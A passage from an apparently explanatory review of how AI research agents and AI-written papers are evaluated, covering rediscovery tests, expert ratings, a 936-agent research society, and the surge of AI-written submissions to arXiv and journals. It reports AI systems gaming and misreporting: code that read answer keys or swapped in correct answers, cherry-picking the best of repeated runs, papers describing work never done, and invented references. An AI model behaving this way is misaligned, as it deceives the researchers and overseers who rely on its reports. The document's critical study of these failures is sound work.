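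The materials also helped the agents. In the planning task, they received a trained network to examine, and one of the 11 findings is that the network's plans can be read from a particular kind of layer, which is a natural place to look. Stephen Chung is an author of both the Station study and the planning paper, so one of the people setting up that task knew its answer unusually well. The competing systems had the same question and materials, so none of this explains why Station beat them. But it does mean that 62.7% is a share of what was left to find after someone had chosen the problem, suspected the answer and built the apparatus.

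The score also leaves out most mistakes. A report earns credit for each withheld finding it contains and loses nothing for other false claims unless they contradict one of those findings. An 8,000-word report has room for many such errors. A report with seven correct findings and 20 such errors would score as well as one with only the seven findings, and a reader who didn't know the answers couldn't tell which claims to believe. The grading looks reliable, at least on the planning task. One of the original paper's authors, who didn't know which system had written each report, agreed with the grader on 64 of 66 judgements for that task.

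### What a clean test would need

A clean test needs a finding that the base model cannot have read, and researchers should check this by asking the model questions about the subject itself. The model must also be able to follow the discovery when someone explains it. The prompt should contain false leads as well as real ones. The researchers should publish every answer the system gave, because a person who knows what to look for will find a hint of the photon in enough text. They should also count wrong claims. Some human researchers who haven't seen the answer should get the same question and materials, since nobody knows whether they would recover 40% of a paper's findings or 90%.

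Numbers would make the marking easier where the field allows them. For light that grazes the Sun, which has mass $M$ and radius $R$, the equivalence principle alone gives a deflection of

$$\frac{2GM}{c^2R} \approx 0.87 \text{ arcseconds}$$

and full general relativity gives twice that (Einstein's figure of 0.83 came from slightly different inputs). A system that arrived at 1.75 arcseconds, and at the extra 43 arcseconds a century in Mercury's orbit, without having read either number, would have something much harder to dismiss than a suggestive phrase.

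For current models, unpublished research might be the best source of questions. A laboratory could give agents its question and materials on the day a project starts, seal their report, and open it when its own researchers have finished. The answer couldn't have leaked, and nobody could have shaped the prompt around it. The researchers' work would also provide the human comparison. But the laboratory wouldn't know in advance whether there was anything to find, and it would have to report the projects in which neither side found much.

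## Expert ratings of AI-generated ideas and papers

Rediscovery tests only measure whether a system can find what people have already found. When a system proposes something new, there is no known answer to compare it with, so researchers ask experts to rate it. Some studies ask experts to rate untested ideas, and others ask them to rate finished papers. An idea can get high ratings before anyone tries it and low ratings once it has become a paper.

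### Ideas drawn from scientists' own papers

Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*, invited the scientists who wrote 121,640 recent preprints to rate hypotheses that language models had derived from their papers. Most of the preprints were in biology and medicine, with some in social science and chemistry. They avoided arXiv, the main preprint server for physics and computer science, because models have trained on so much of it.

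A language model picked out from each preprint the puzzle the authors set out to solve, the background facts and the authors' own hypotheses. Bao and colleagues discarded any puzzle or background that came too close to giving the hypothesis away, then had 26 models propose hypotheses from what remained. Nineteen were ordinary chat models. Five were reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and two were agents that search the web.

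Each scientist received the five hypotheses for their paper that differed most from one another in meaning. They rated each one for novelty, feasibility, probability of being true and their willingness to adopt it. In all, 6,749 scientists returned 25,139 usable sets of ratings.

That is about one scientist for every 18 preprints. Those who replied resembled those who didn't in every way the researchers could observe, but people with strong opinions about AI may still have been more likely to reply. The scientists also saw a more varied set of ideas than a single model would normally produce.

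To measure how alike the ideas were, Bao and colleagues turned each hypothesis into a vector, a long list of numbers chosen so that texts with similar meanings point in similar directions. They then took the cosine of the angle between two vectors:

$$\text{similarity} = \frac{\vec a \cdot \vec b}{|\vec a|\,|\vec b|}$$

By this measure, the chat models proposed much the same ideas as each other. The reasoning models' ideas were more varied and differed more from the human authors' ideas. Model size alone didn't explain the difference between the two groups.

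Distance in meaning is only a rough guide to scientific difference, though. "This drug shortens the illness" and "this drug does not shorten the illness" contradict each other but would probably score as very similar. The second is a null hypothesis, a claim that there is no effect, relationship or difference. Human authors seldom proposed null hypotheses, and every model, including the agents that could search the web, proposed them even less often.

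Bao and colleagues suggest that models have learned this from the literature, because scientists tend not to publish failed experiments. That is plausible, but the comparison is slightly biased against the models. The human hypotheses came from finished papers, so researchers who had already found no effect could write the hypothesis to match. A model that doesn't propose null hypotheses unprompted may also produce good ones when asked.

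### What scientists want to adopt

The scientists cared most about whether an idea was likely to be true. Each extra point for probability was associated with a 0.31-point increase in willingness to adopt the idea, compared with 0.13 for feasibility and 0.12 for novelty. By those figures, scientists would be slightly less willing to adopt an idea if it gained a point for novelty but lost half a point for probability.

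They also preferred ideas that resembled their own, rating them as less novel but more feasible and more likely to be true. Some of this may be good judgement, since they had tested their own hypotheses and knew the results. But they were more willing to adopt familiar ideas even after the analysis controlled for their quality ratings, which looks more like bias. More senior scientists were less willing to adopt AI ideas, although they didn't rate the ideas' quality any lower.

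The social scientists rated the AI ideas as less novel, less feasible and less probable than scientists in the other fields did. Bao and colleagues suggest that a model trained to reproduce the consensus has little to draw on in a field without one.

Language models were poor at predicting any of these ratings. The researchers gave three models the same instructions and rating scale as the scientists, and no model's ratings had a correlation above 0.35 with the scientists' ratings on any measure. The models' ratings clustered in the upper middle of the scale. Every existing automated method did about as well as chance at identifying which of two hypotheses a scientist had found more novel.

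This matters because many scaffolds use a language model to rank ideas before running any experiments. Suppose a system generates 20 ideas whose quality follows a bell curve. On average, the best of them will be about 1.87 standard deviations better than the mean. If a judge's scores have a correlation of $r$ with quality, the idea it ranks first will on average be better than the mean by only

$$r \times 1.87 = 0.35 \times 1.87 \approx 0.65$$

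standard deviations. So even at the highest correlation that Bao and colleagues measured, the system would lose about two thirds of the benefit of having 20 ideas to choose from.

Bao and colleagues then trained a small open-weight model, Qwen3-14B, on the scientists' ratings. It gives each hypothesis a score $s$, and training adjusts the scores so that this formula predicts which of two hypotheses a scientist preferred:

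$$P(i \text{ preferred to } j) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s_i - s_j)}}$$

The biology version of the model picked the more novel hypothesis in 69% of the pairs it wasn't trained on. For comparison, two reviewers at the same conference agree about which of two papers is better 61% of the time. The model's result suggests that some of what people call research taste is regular enough for a model to learn from examples. It doesn't show that the model judges better than a reviewer, because the two tasks are different.

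The model learned what scientists like, including their preference for probable ideas over new ones. Using its scores as a reward could produce a system that proposes safer ideas.

### Different models, similar ideas

Bisht and colleagues found that models from different companies tend to propose similar hypotheses. In their "hypothesis hivemind" experiment, this happened in two natural sciences, both on interpretation tasks and on open-ended hypothesis tasks.

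This is consistent with Bao and colleagues' finding that reasoning models produce a wider range of ideas than chat models, because those ideas can still be too similar for a laboratory that wants a dozen different leads. They also found no sign that models from the same company produce more similar ideas than models from different companies, so switching to another company's model may not help much.

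The same problem arises when models rate ideas. If the errors of $n$ judges have a correlation of $\rho$ with one another, averaging their ratings is worth only as much as averaging this many independent judges:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

With 12 judges and a correlation of 0.5, that comes to about 1.8.

The prompt also strongly influences which ideas an AI proposes. *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (Fujimura, 2026) describes 13 trial runs in which a coding agent chose its own subject. In one run, where the instructions set the field as computer science, seven of the agent's 15 candidate questions concerned storage, caching and similar constraints. The instructions had imposed the same kind of constraints on the run itself, so the agent seems to have taken its topics from its own working conditions. It also repeated many of the previous run's questions, which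 it could not see.

Fujimura then removed the field and added a sentence suggesting problems in society that the agent could study with open data. In the next run, 14 of the 15 candidates were about such problems. Other parts of the instructions had changed too, so this wasn't a controlled experiment. Still, it suggests an easy way to widen the range of ideas, though it leaves a person to decide what the system should focus on.

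### When people carried the ideas out

In the best-known comparison with human ideas, from 2024, Chenglei Si, Diyi Yang and Tatsunori Hashimoto at Stanford University recruited more than 100 researchers in language technology. Some wrote ideas, and others reviewed them alongside a language model's ideas without knowing which were which. A model had rewritten all the ideas in the same style so that the reviewers wouldn't be judging the prose. The reviewers gave the AI ideas an average of about 5.6 out of 10 for novelty and the human ideas about 4.8, but they rated the AI ideas slightly less feasible.

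In a 2025 follow-up, Si and colleagues randomly assigned the ideas to 43 researchers, who each spent about 100 hours carrying one out and wrote a short paper on the results. New reviewers then rated the papers. Scores fell more for the AI ideas than for the human ideas, and as Fujimura notes, the AI ideas lost their advantage.

One likely reason is that an idea can seem novel because nobody has tried it. Some ideas remain untried because people who know the area can see that they won't work, or that the experiment would cost too much. A reviewer reading a two-page proposal may miss this, but someone who spends 100 hours on the idea will notice.

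Some AI-generated ideas also seem novel when they aren't. In 2025 Tarun Gupta and Danish Pruthi, at the Indian Institute of Science, gave 13 experts 50 AI-written research documents and told them to look for signs of plagiarism. The experts judged that 24% of the documents matched the method of an existing paper step by step or borrowed heavily from earlier work, without acknowledging it. Reviewers normally take a submission in good faith and don't search this hard, so they may call an AI idea novel only because they haven't read the paper it came from.

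All three studies used models that are now old, but their findings are still the reason to distrust a high rating for an idea that nobody has carried out or checked against the literature.

### A conference for AI authors

A finished paper gives experts more to judge than an idea does. Workshop reviewers gave one of The AI Scientist's papers an above-average score. Undark reports that reviewers at another event accepted three of four papers that Carl, a system from the company Autoscience Institute, produced with varying amounts of human help. Both cases involved a few selected papers. Many more were submitted to Agents4Science, a conference for AI first authors held online in October 2025, which accepted Trehan and Chopra's paper.

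Bianchi, Queen and colleagues (2025) organised Agents4Science and describe it in *Exploring the use of AI authors and reviewers at Agents4Science*. They received 253 complete submissions. Three language models reviewed each one, human experts reviewed the 79 with the best average scores, and the organisers accepted 48.

The AI reviewers differed considerably in how strictly they scored. On a scale from 1 to 6, GPT-5 gave an average of 2.3, Claude Sonnet 4 gave 3.0 and Gemini 2.5 Pro gave 4.2. On the 79 papers that people also reviewed, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 differed from the human score by about one point on average, and Gemini by 2.7. Gemini called one paper groundbreaking and "technically flawless", but the human reviewer suspected that the paper either had unfinished experiments or reported only the good results.

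Because people reviewed only the papers that the models had already rated highly, nobody knows how many good papers the models turned away.

The organisers also ran a program that searched for every cited work. In 56% of submissions, it couldn't find at least one reference, although some of the missing references may exist. The human co-authors complained in their notes of invented references, exaggerated results and a lack of creativity.

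Authors had to disclose how much of the work AI had done. They reported that AI had done at least 95% of every stage in about 23% of submissions, but in only 15% of accepted papers. Bianchi and colleagues take this to suggest that better papers had more human involvement. But these percentages correspond to only about 7 acceptances among 59 such papers and 41 among the other 194, and chance alone would produce a difference that large roughly one time in nine. With a threshold of more than half of every stage, the share was almost the same among all submissions (57%) as among accepted papers (55%).

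### Nine hundred agents and a journal of their own

A year later, *A Society of AI Scientists* (Rehaan Ahmad, Samuel Schmidgall and colleagues, November 2026) reported on a much larger project that tested what agents do when they can also build on one another's work. Its 936 agents shared a preprint server and a chat workspace for 12 weeks. Thirty-five human laboratories ran the agents, about two thirds of them on Claude models. People chose the topics, hardware and budgets, but were not supposed to write code or edit papers. Maier (2026) describes the project in detail in *A Society of 936 AI Scientists*.

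The agents wrote 936 studies. Most were experiments on small open-weight language models, so anyone could check a result by running the code. Báo Mới's *Gần 1.000 tác nhân AI cùng tham gia nghiên cứu khoa học* (2026) cautions that the project included no physical experiments and that the laboratories themselves reported how much people had intervened.

The agents were good at checking numbers. Some audited earlier studies by recomputing the main findings from the saved output files, and they reproduced every claim they tested. In the first laboratory, 20 of 62 agents publicly corrected their own claims before publication. Although models rarely propose null hypotheses, these agents readily reported null results once those earned as much credit as positive ones. Only 22.6% of the studies reported support for their main hypothesis.

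In the last week, one laboratory founded the *Journal of Agent Research*, with agents as editors and referees. It obtained 1,408 reviews for less than four cents each. When the referees stopped because their credit had run out, the editor agent read the code of three submissions instead and found that none did what its paper claimed. One program looked up the answer key, another gave the model the functions it was supposed to discover, and a third replaced failed attempts with the right answer. After the editor's warning, a different agent checked its own submission and found that the answers had leaked into the experiment. Without the leak, accuracy fell from 91.7% to 64.6%.

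Referees that read only the text did much worse. In one test, they caught the flaw in 11 of 16 faulty drafts, but they also raised the same objection to 10 of the 16 corrected versions, penalising them for openly mentioning the limitation. They were right in 17 of 32 cases (53%), which is close to guessing.

A guest editor then turned 276 of the referees' criticisms into scripts and ran them on the data. The headline conclusion failed for 77 of the 156 criticisms that referees had called major and 24 of the 120 they had called minor. This doesn't contradict the successful audits, because a number can match its output file exactly without supporting the conclusion.

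### Treating "not significant" as "no effect"

Ahmad and colleagues found the agents weakest at interpretation. Of 552 abstracts that reported null results, 68% presented a result that wasn't statistically significant as proof that there was no effect.

A small example shows what is wrong with this. Suppose an agent tests a new training method on 100 questions and the standard method on another 100, and both get 80% right. The 95% confidence interval for the difference between them is

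$$0 \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.8 \times 0.2}{100} + \frac{0.8 \times 0.2}{100}} \approx \pm 0.11$$

The new method could therefore be up to 11 percentage points better or 11 points worse. Many researchers would welcome a three-point improvement, but an experiment of this size would detect one less than one time in ten. The agent would need about 2,600 questions for each method to detect it four times in five. The small experiment shows only that any difference is probably smaller than 11 points.

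People often make this mistake too. In 2019 Valentin Amrhein, Sander Greenland and Blake McShane reported in *Nature* that about half of 791 journal articles had wrongly interpreted a non-significant result as no effect. The agents' rate of 68% is worse, but the two samples are too different for a close comparison. The mistake still counts against the agents' understanding, because any of them could presumably have given the textbook definition of significance. Mancoridis and colleagues found a similar gap between defining a concept and using it.

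Agents also mistook faults in their experimental setups for findings. One agent sent requests too quickly, received thousands of error messages, and plotted them as a "collapse" in a model's ability to improve itself.

### How new was the agents' work?

Ahmad and colleagues compared 202 of the agents' studies with similar human preprints from the same months. Two Gemini models rated the full texts without the authors' names. *Почти тысяча ИИ-агентов за 3 месяца создала научное сообщество с собственным журналом* (2026) gives the average scores out of ten:

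| Measure | Agents' studies | Human preprints |
|---|---|---|
| Claims match the evidence | 9.32 | 7.23 |
| Experimental rigour | 9.02 | 7.00 |
| Novelty | 7.05 | 7.45 |
| Significance | 7.04 | 7.34 |

These scores deserve very little weight, because all 21 text-only judges that Ahmad and colleagues tried in the same study failed a simple check that used text with its words scrambled. The score of 9.32 is especially hard to believe because it implies that agents hardly ever overstate their results. In fact, 68% of the null-result abstracts overstated theirs, and the agents' own journal flagged exaggerated claims in about three quarters of its submissions. The Gemini judges may have rewarded prose that sounded careful.

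The human lead of 0.4 points on novelty is no more trustworthy, because automated judges predicted scientists' views of novelty poorly. Maier also reports that the agents' overall advantage came entirely from the first laboratory, which used a structured procedure for replication. Papers from the other 34 laboratories did not differ significantly from the human ones.

The agents' most popular subject was continual learning, the problem of teaching a network new things without making it forget old ones. Ahmad and colleagues also compared 125 of the agents' studies on it with 166 human papers that leading conferences had accepted in 2025 and 2026, looking at what each contributed rather than scoring it out of ten. About 90% of the human papers introduced a new method, phenomenon, benchmark, measure or problem, compared with 20% of the agents' studies. A fix that beat the strongest existing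 method appeared in 76% of the human papers and 11% of the agents' studies. The agents typically did no more than diagnose a problem in a test they had built themselves. Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists’ outputs ‘less novel’ than human work* quotes the researchers as saying that, without human direction, agents "clustered around small open-weight models and incremental benchmark variants".

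The human papers had already passed peer review, though, while nobody had selected the agents' studies that way. Suppose a conference accepted a quarter of the 125 studies, or about 31. If it selected only for novelty, it would accept all 25 that introduced something new, and their share would rise from 20% to about 80%. If it selected only for fixes that beat the best method, their share would rise from 11% to about 45%, still well below the human papers' 76%.

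Human researchers also select which work to submit. They often drop a project when their fix fails, while these agents got full credit for reporting the failure. So the true gap is smaller than the one between 20% and 90%, though it's hard to say by how much. The right comparison would be with everything a group of human researchers tried over 12 weeks, including what they abandoned.

### Researchers mark agents on their own questions

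Some of the most informative ratings come from people who have just spent months on the same question. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), by a team based at Princeton University, reports such ratings from what it calls shadow evaluations. The team chose two unpublished papers to avoid leakage, gave agents their central questions, and then asked the papers' authors to grade the results.

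In the main runs, agents using Claude Opus 4.8 had six days for each question. According to R&D World's *AI agents with $3,000 budget flunk open-ended AI research assignment*, the two papers scored 2 and 1 out of 6, both rejections. Each agent spent less than half of its budget.

AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* reports that expert reviewers found some of the agents' proposed directions impressive. But the agents quickly dropped those directions based on poor or synthetic data and pursued weaker ones. Their own automated reviews raised many of the objections that the experts later made, and the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. This is another example of the gap between ideas and execution, though here the agents had to carry out the ideas themselves.

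The study covered only two papers, too few to show how often this happens. The graders also knew that AI had written the papers, and may have preferred their own approach. Bao and colleagues measured a preference for familiar ideas, which is a good reason to take that possibility seriously, although it would hardly explain a score of 1 for sound work.

The research group Epoch AI grades agents against the standards it sets for its own employees. Its first round, in October 2026, tested six models on 11 tasks, such as planning research and writing short articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, report that the best two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. Epoch would have rejected or sent back every piece of work.

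In one of these tasks, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment with an answer-length limit so low that 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer. It then presented those failures as a key finding about the models. An older model had made the same kind of mistake with the "collapse" that consisted of error messages.

In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported on another six models, none of which met the employee standard on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two are about level on Epoch's index of benchmark results, so the benchmarks barely measure whatever separates them at this kind of work. On the research tasks, models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and had trouble picking out the important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, which is another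 reason not to let models judge novelty.

Epoch's staff wrote both the tasks and the grading standard, so a model could lose marks for not following Epoch's house style. This is a bigger concern for charts than for a pilot experiment that doesn't work.

Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University gave AI systems harder questions. Inc. Russia reports that specialists from US national laboratories supplied 15 open problems in areas such as plasma physics and materials science, and nine systems attempted all of them. None of the 135 resulting papers met all the specialists' conditions, and 114 failed a check for scientific honesty, mostly because they described work that the system hadn't done.

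GPT-6 Astra produced 11 papers out of 15 without a violation, while GPT-5.6 Sol produced six and Claude Opus 5.5 four. But GPT-6 Astra was also the judge, and human scientists agreed with its verdicts on scientific quality only about two thirds of the time, so another judge needs to confirm its lead.

### What a rating can miss

Reviewers who see only a manuscript can't tell how many attempts lie behind it. NDTV's *New Study Claims AI Agents May Be "Skilled" Researchers* reports that Nihar Shah's team caught AI scientist systems running an experiment several times and reporting only the best outcome, which took "a lot of sleuthing" to discover. If a method has no effect and a system tests it ten times at the usual 5% threshold, the chance of at least one significant result is

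$$1 - 0.95^{10} \approx 40\%$$

A careful expert would rate the resulting paper highly, and on the evidence in the paper the expert would be right to.

A paper's writing style can also raise or lower its score. Gemini's praise at Agents4Science shows how a confidently written paper can impress a reviewer that doesn't check it. In the shadow evaluations, one expert complained that the agents hedged so heavily that their prose obscured what they had done. Better writing would probably have raised their scores a little without improving the research.

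Access to code doesn't show whether a result is important, because that often takes years to become clear. Bisht and colleagues cite Dan Shechtman, who in 1982 saw a diffraction pattern with a fivefold symmetry that crystallographers considered impossible. His colleagues were hostile to the finding for several years, and he received the Nobel Prize in Chemistry for it only in 2011. A panel of experts in 1982 would probably have given his idea top marks for novelty and very low marks for probability, and the scientists in Bao's study cared far more about probability.

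Even in ordinary cases, ratings predict later influence poorly. Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, who ran the NeurIPS conference in 2014, later found no correlation between reviewers' scores for accepted papers and how often other researchers cited them. Expert ratings are therefore much better at identifying bad research than at picking out insights. A rejection from people who know the question well is strong evidence against the work, but a high novelty score, for a human or an AI, means that the work may be worth following up.

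### Is the novelty gap closing?

Language models may never have lagged behind people at producing ideas that look new to experts. Si and colleagues found in 2024 that experts rated the models' ideas as more novel than people's. But evidence from 2026 suggests that people are still better at turning an idea into a result that holds up. The agents in Ahmad's study seldom introduced anything new, and the experts in the shadow evaluations rejected both papers.

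The evidence of progress in reliability is stronger. If GPT-6 Astra's verdicts are even roughly right, the newest systems invent results much less often than those from earlier in 2026. The best score in Epoch's tests rose from 65% in October to 82% in November, although the two rounds may not be directly comparable. A system that runs its experiments properly will waste fewer good ideas, so some of the novelty gap could close even if the ideas themselves don't improve. Ahmad and colleagues expect stronger models to fix many of the coding errors, but think that asking original questions will still depend on people.

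None of these studies measured novelty in the same way across successive generations of models, so they don't show a trend. The public archive of the 936 studies, which includes the code, data and chat logs, makes it possible to measure one. Human specialists could rate the 202 pairs of papers that the Gemini models rated, with access to the code but without knowing which papers came from agents. The laboratories could then give next year's models the same topics and budgets, and have the same specialists rate the new studies mixed in with the old ones.

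## What the growing volume of papers shows

Expert ratings cover only the papers that someone chose to have rated. Publication records cover far more, so they are better for checking whether slop is filling the literature. But these records rarely include details of how the authors worked, so researchers have to infer AI use from a paper's wording or date. They usually judge the paper's quality by whether a journal or conference accepted it.

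### arXiv's cap

The preprint server arXiv received 9,869 submissions in September 2016, 20,569 in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026. If submissions had kept growing at the 2016–2024 rate of about 9.6% a year, the September 2026 figure would have been about 24,700.

arXiv's *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026) announced that from 1 October each person could submit only two papers per calendar month. Boboris called the cap a stopgap while arXiv improves its moderation and works out what rate is reasonable for authors who use AI. September's submissions had generated almost 9,000 support tickets.

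Gault (2026), a reporter at 404 Media, quotes arXiv's other reasons. Moderators were seeing more thin papers on narrow subjects, more studies split into several papers, and a growing amount of dense text written by AI. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, said that a fairly small share of authors were submitting many low-quality papers and delaying everyone else's. Xataka's *El mayor repositorio científico del mundo ha colapsado tras recibir 40.000 pre-prints* (2026) describes a four-page submission with fifty subsections, some of them empty. Such a paper is easy to reject, but arXiv has only 150 to 300 volunteer moderators, so each would have had to look at between 135 and 270 papers in September.

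The total still rose in October, to another record of 42,152 submissions, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026), though the daily rate rose only 1%. One month of data is not enough to judge whether the cap works, and the total might have been higher without it. According to The Insider (2026), a paper with several authors counts only against the person who uploads it, so co-authors can take turns uploading.

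arXiv's counts don't show how many of the extra papers involved AI. The Insider reports that submissions to the artificial intelligence category grew more than sixfold in two years, and some of that must come from more people studying AI.

Paper counts can also mislead because of how a search dates the papers. In early 2026 the mathematician Peter Woit looked up recent papers in theoretical high-energy physics and found that the number for January had risen from 659 to 1,137 in a year. He then issued a correction in *Looks Like it is Happening…* (Woit, 2026), explaining that the search had probably sorted papers by their latest revision. By original submission date, the number had risen from 544 to 617, or 13%.

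### Polished prose stops being a good sign

To find out how AI affects scientists' output, researchers need to know which scientists use it. In *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (*Science*, 2025), Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues inferred this from the abstracts of 2.1 million preprints. The preprints date from January 2018 to June 2024 and come from arXiv, the biology server bioRxiv and the social science server SSRN.

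They took abstracts from before 2023, had GPT-3.5 rewrite them, and compared how often each word appeared in the two versions. In effect, the method treats a new abstract as a mixture:

$$P(\text{word}) = (1-\alpha)\,P_{\text{human}}(\text{word}) + \alpha\,P_{\text{model}}(\text{word})$$

It then estimates the share $\alpha$ that best fits the words in the text. Kusumegi and colleagues counted an author as a user of language models from the first paper whose $\alpha$ passed a threshold. They left out papers on core AI subjects so that the growth of that field wouldn't distort the results.

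Researchers who started using language models posted 36.2% more papers on arXiv, 52.9% more on bioRxiv and 59.8% more on SSRN than similar researchers who hadn't. The gains ranged from 23.7% for researchers on arXiv with Caucasian names at institutions in English-speaking countries to 89.3% for researchers on bioRxiv with Asian names at institutions in Asia. This pattern suggests that much of the gain came from writing in English becoming easier.

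The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. An author counts as a "user" only once they post a flagged paper, so the recorded start of use tends to fall in a productive period. Kusumegi and colleagues acknowledge this problem and don't claim to have shown cause and effect.

They also examined whether complex writing still goes with good research. They measured complexity by reversing the Flesch Reading Ease score, which falls as sentences and words get longer:

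$$\text{Reading Ease} = 206.8 - 1.015\,\frac{\text{words}}{\text{sentences}} - 84.6\,\frac{\text{syllables}}{\text{words}}$$

As a rough measure of quality, they checked whether each preprint posted since 2023 had appeared in a peer-reviewed journal or conference by June 2024. More complex papers were more likely to have appeared in one if they showed no sign of AI writing, but less likely if they did. Reviewers' scores for 7,243 submissions to the 2024 ICLR conference showed the same reversal.

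Before language models, writing complex academic prose took time and some command of the subject, so the prose was weak evidence of both. Now anyone can have a model write it. The detector misses model-written text that authors have heavily edited, so the finding applies mainly to papers whose authors left much of the model's text unchanged.

### A journal audits its own submissions

In *More Versus Better*, Gartenberg, Hasan and colleagues (2026) studied all 6,957 first submissions made from January 2021 to February 2026 to *Organization Science*, a management journal they work on. They had access to what editors thought of the rejected papers, which preprint servers don't show.

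They ran each abstract through Pangram, a commercial detector that scores how much of a text seems AI-generated. An independent test of an earlier version found that it wrongly flagged fewer than one human text in a thousand. Nearly all the abstracts from before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 scored as human. In a sample of 230 full manuscripts, papers with high-scoring abstracts usually had a lot of AI text in the rest of the paper too.

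Submissions rose 42% between January 2022–November 2023 and the same months two years later. Papers with little or no AI text became less common, so papers with more of it accounted for the whole increase. Editors treated them very differently:

| AI score of the abstract | Submissions since ChatGPT | Rejected without review | Invited to revise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 15% | 2,754 | 43.7% | 11.9% |
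| 15–30% | 771 | 38.9% | 13.1% |
| 30–70% | 717 | 56.8% | 5.6% |
| Over 70% | 473 | 69.6% | 3.2% |

The 3.2% is slightly too low, because 46 of those 473 papers had received neither a rejection nor an invitation and were presumably still under review. If those 46 do as well as the reviewed papers in their group, the figure will still be under 5%.

It is unclear whether AI writing itself makes papers worse. When Gartenberg and colleagues compared papers by the same author with more and less AI text, the difference in editors' decisions was no longer statistically significant. Heavy AI use may mostly be a sign of authors who would have submitted weaker papers anyway. Or too few authors may have submitted both kinds of paper for a difference to show up.

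The audit also casts doubt on complex prose as a general sign of quality. At *Organization Science*, easier abstracts had a slightly better chance of passing the first screening, while Kusumegi and colleagues found the opposite for human-written preprints. In both studies, AI-written abstracts were harder to read.

The journal had published very little of this text by early 2026, and nearly all its published abstracts scored under 15%. To keep it out, the journal went from six deputy editors to eleven and from about 30 active senior editors to 60.

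### One dataset, hundreds of similar papers

Other journals accept more papers. The National Health and Nutrition Examination Survey (NHANES) interviews and examines about 10,000 Americans every two years and publishes the results for anyone to use. It covers hundreds of variables, so an author can pair almost any measurement with almost any illness and look for a correlation.

In *Explosion of formulaic research articles* (2025), Suchak, Aliu and colleagues found 341 papers that do this with a single measurement and a single condition. Journals published an average of four a year from 2014 to 2021, then 33 in 2022, 82 in 2023 and 190 in roughly the first nine months of 2024.

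Twenty-eight of the papers linked something to depression, and each reported a statistically significant result. None allowed for the fact that others were testing other variables in the same data. Suchak and colleagues applied a correction that ranks the $p$-values from smallest to largest and adjusts the one in place $k$ like this:

$$p_{\text{adjusted}} = p \times \frac{28}{k} \times \left(1 + \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{3} + \cdots + \frac{1}{28}\right)$$

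The bracket is about 3.93. A link between muscle mass and depression had the 15th-smallest p-value, 0.008. The correction raises it to $0.008 \times 28/15 \times 3.93 \approx 0.059$, above the usual threshold of 0.05. Fifteen of the 28 results lost significance this way.

That number depends heavily on the method. A common milder correction leaves out the bracket, and all 28 results would survive it. But neither version accounts for the variables that people tried and didn't publish. The original $p$-values are more revealing. Of the 28, 13 (46%) lie between 0.02 and 0.05. When there is no real effect, 60% of significant results fall in that range, but when studies have an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, only about 15% do. The observed share suggests that many of these findings are false or come from studies too weak to test them.

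Some of the papers also duplicated each other. Maupin, Suchak and colleagues (2025), in *Dramatic increases in redundant publications in the Generative AI era*, found 411 NHANES papers from January 2021 to July 2025 that examined the same exposure and outcome as another paper, with at most small changes such as a different age range. The number of such papers rose from 12 in 2022 to 198 in 2024, while the total number of NHANES papers only doubled. In one year, journals published six papers on whether the same diet and lifestyle score was associated with chronic kidney disease.

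Neither study measured AI use. Suchak and colleagues inferred it largely from the timing, but free software for downloading and analysing NHANES data was available before ChatGPT. Maupin and colleagues say their counts don't show how people produced the duplicates, but they did show how easily a language model could produce them. They used three models to rewrite published papers, which took about two hours per paper, and ran the results through a leading plagiarism checker. No single source accounted for more than 5% of the text, so none of the rewrites would have triggered a warning.

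Three of these papers report that people with low vitamin D are more often depressed. A more careful analysis of the same survey found that the link disappears after accounting for diet quality and whether people can afford enough food. The three papers describe a real correlation but would mislead anyone who wanted to know what would happen if a patient took vitamin D. The three papers have about 30 citations in total, while the more careful analysis has two. An AI scientist system that judged the question by counting papers or citations would reach the wrong answer.

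The problem extends beyond one survey. *Journal of Global Health's Guidelines for Reporting Analyses of Big Data Repositories* describes similar papers based on UK Biobank, a large British collection of genetic and health data.

### More papers on less ground

Easy access to data also affects what good scientists study. In *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus* (*Nature*, January 2026), Hao, Xu and colleagues analysed 41.3 million papers in six natural sciences from 1980 to 2025. They trained a language model to identify which papers used AI as a research method from their titles and abstracts, and its labels agreed well with experts'.

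Scientists who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers a year as those who didn't and received 4.84 times as many citations. They may have been more ambitious or better funded to begin with. The advantage remained when Hao and colleagues compared people with similar early careers, though this comparison can't rule out every such difference.

Collectively, the AI papers covered a narrower range of topics. Hao and colleagues turned each paper into a vector, as Bao and colleagues did with hypotheses, then measured how far apart the papers in a random batch were. The spread was 4.63% smaller for AI papers than for others. They describe this as a smaller volume of topics, but they measured the distance between papers, not the number of topics. The spread was narrower in all six sciences and in more than 70% of about 200 subfields, so the difference is consistent, but it's hard to say how much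 a difference of this size matters. The result also doesn't mean that science as a whole has narrowed by 4.63%, since only 0.75% of the papers used AI.

The most likely cause is the availability of data, since AI methods spread fastest in areas that already had plenty of it, and neither funding nor a topic's popularity explained the pattern. The agents in Du and Chung's rediscovery experiment similarly drifted towards whatever they could easily measure.

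Most of this AI was older machine learning, such as programs that classify images. Language models appear only at the end of the period, and Hao and colleagues treat their results for those years as preliminary. These models may even broaden what scientists read. Kusumegi and colleagues found that authors who started using them became 11.9% more likely to cite books and also cited newer, slightly less famous work.

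### How slop gets past good reviewers

An increase in bad published papers might suggest that reviewers have become careless, but it can happen without any change in how they work. As an illustration, suppose reviewers accept 80% of good papers and 10% of poor ones. If a share $g$ of submissions is good, the share of accepted papers that is good is

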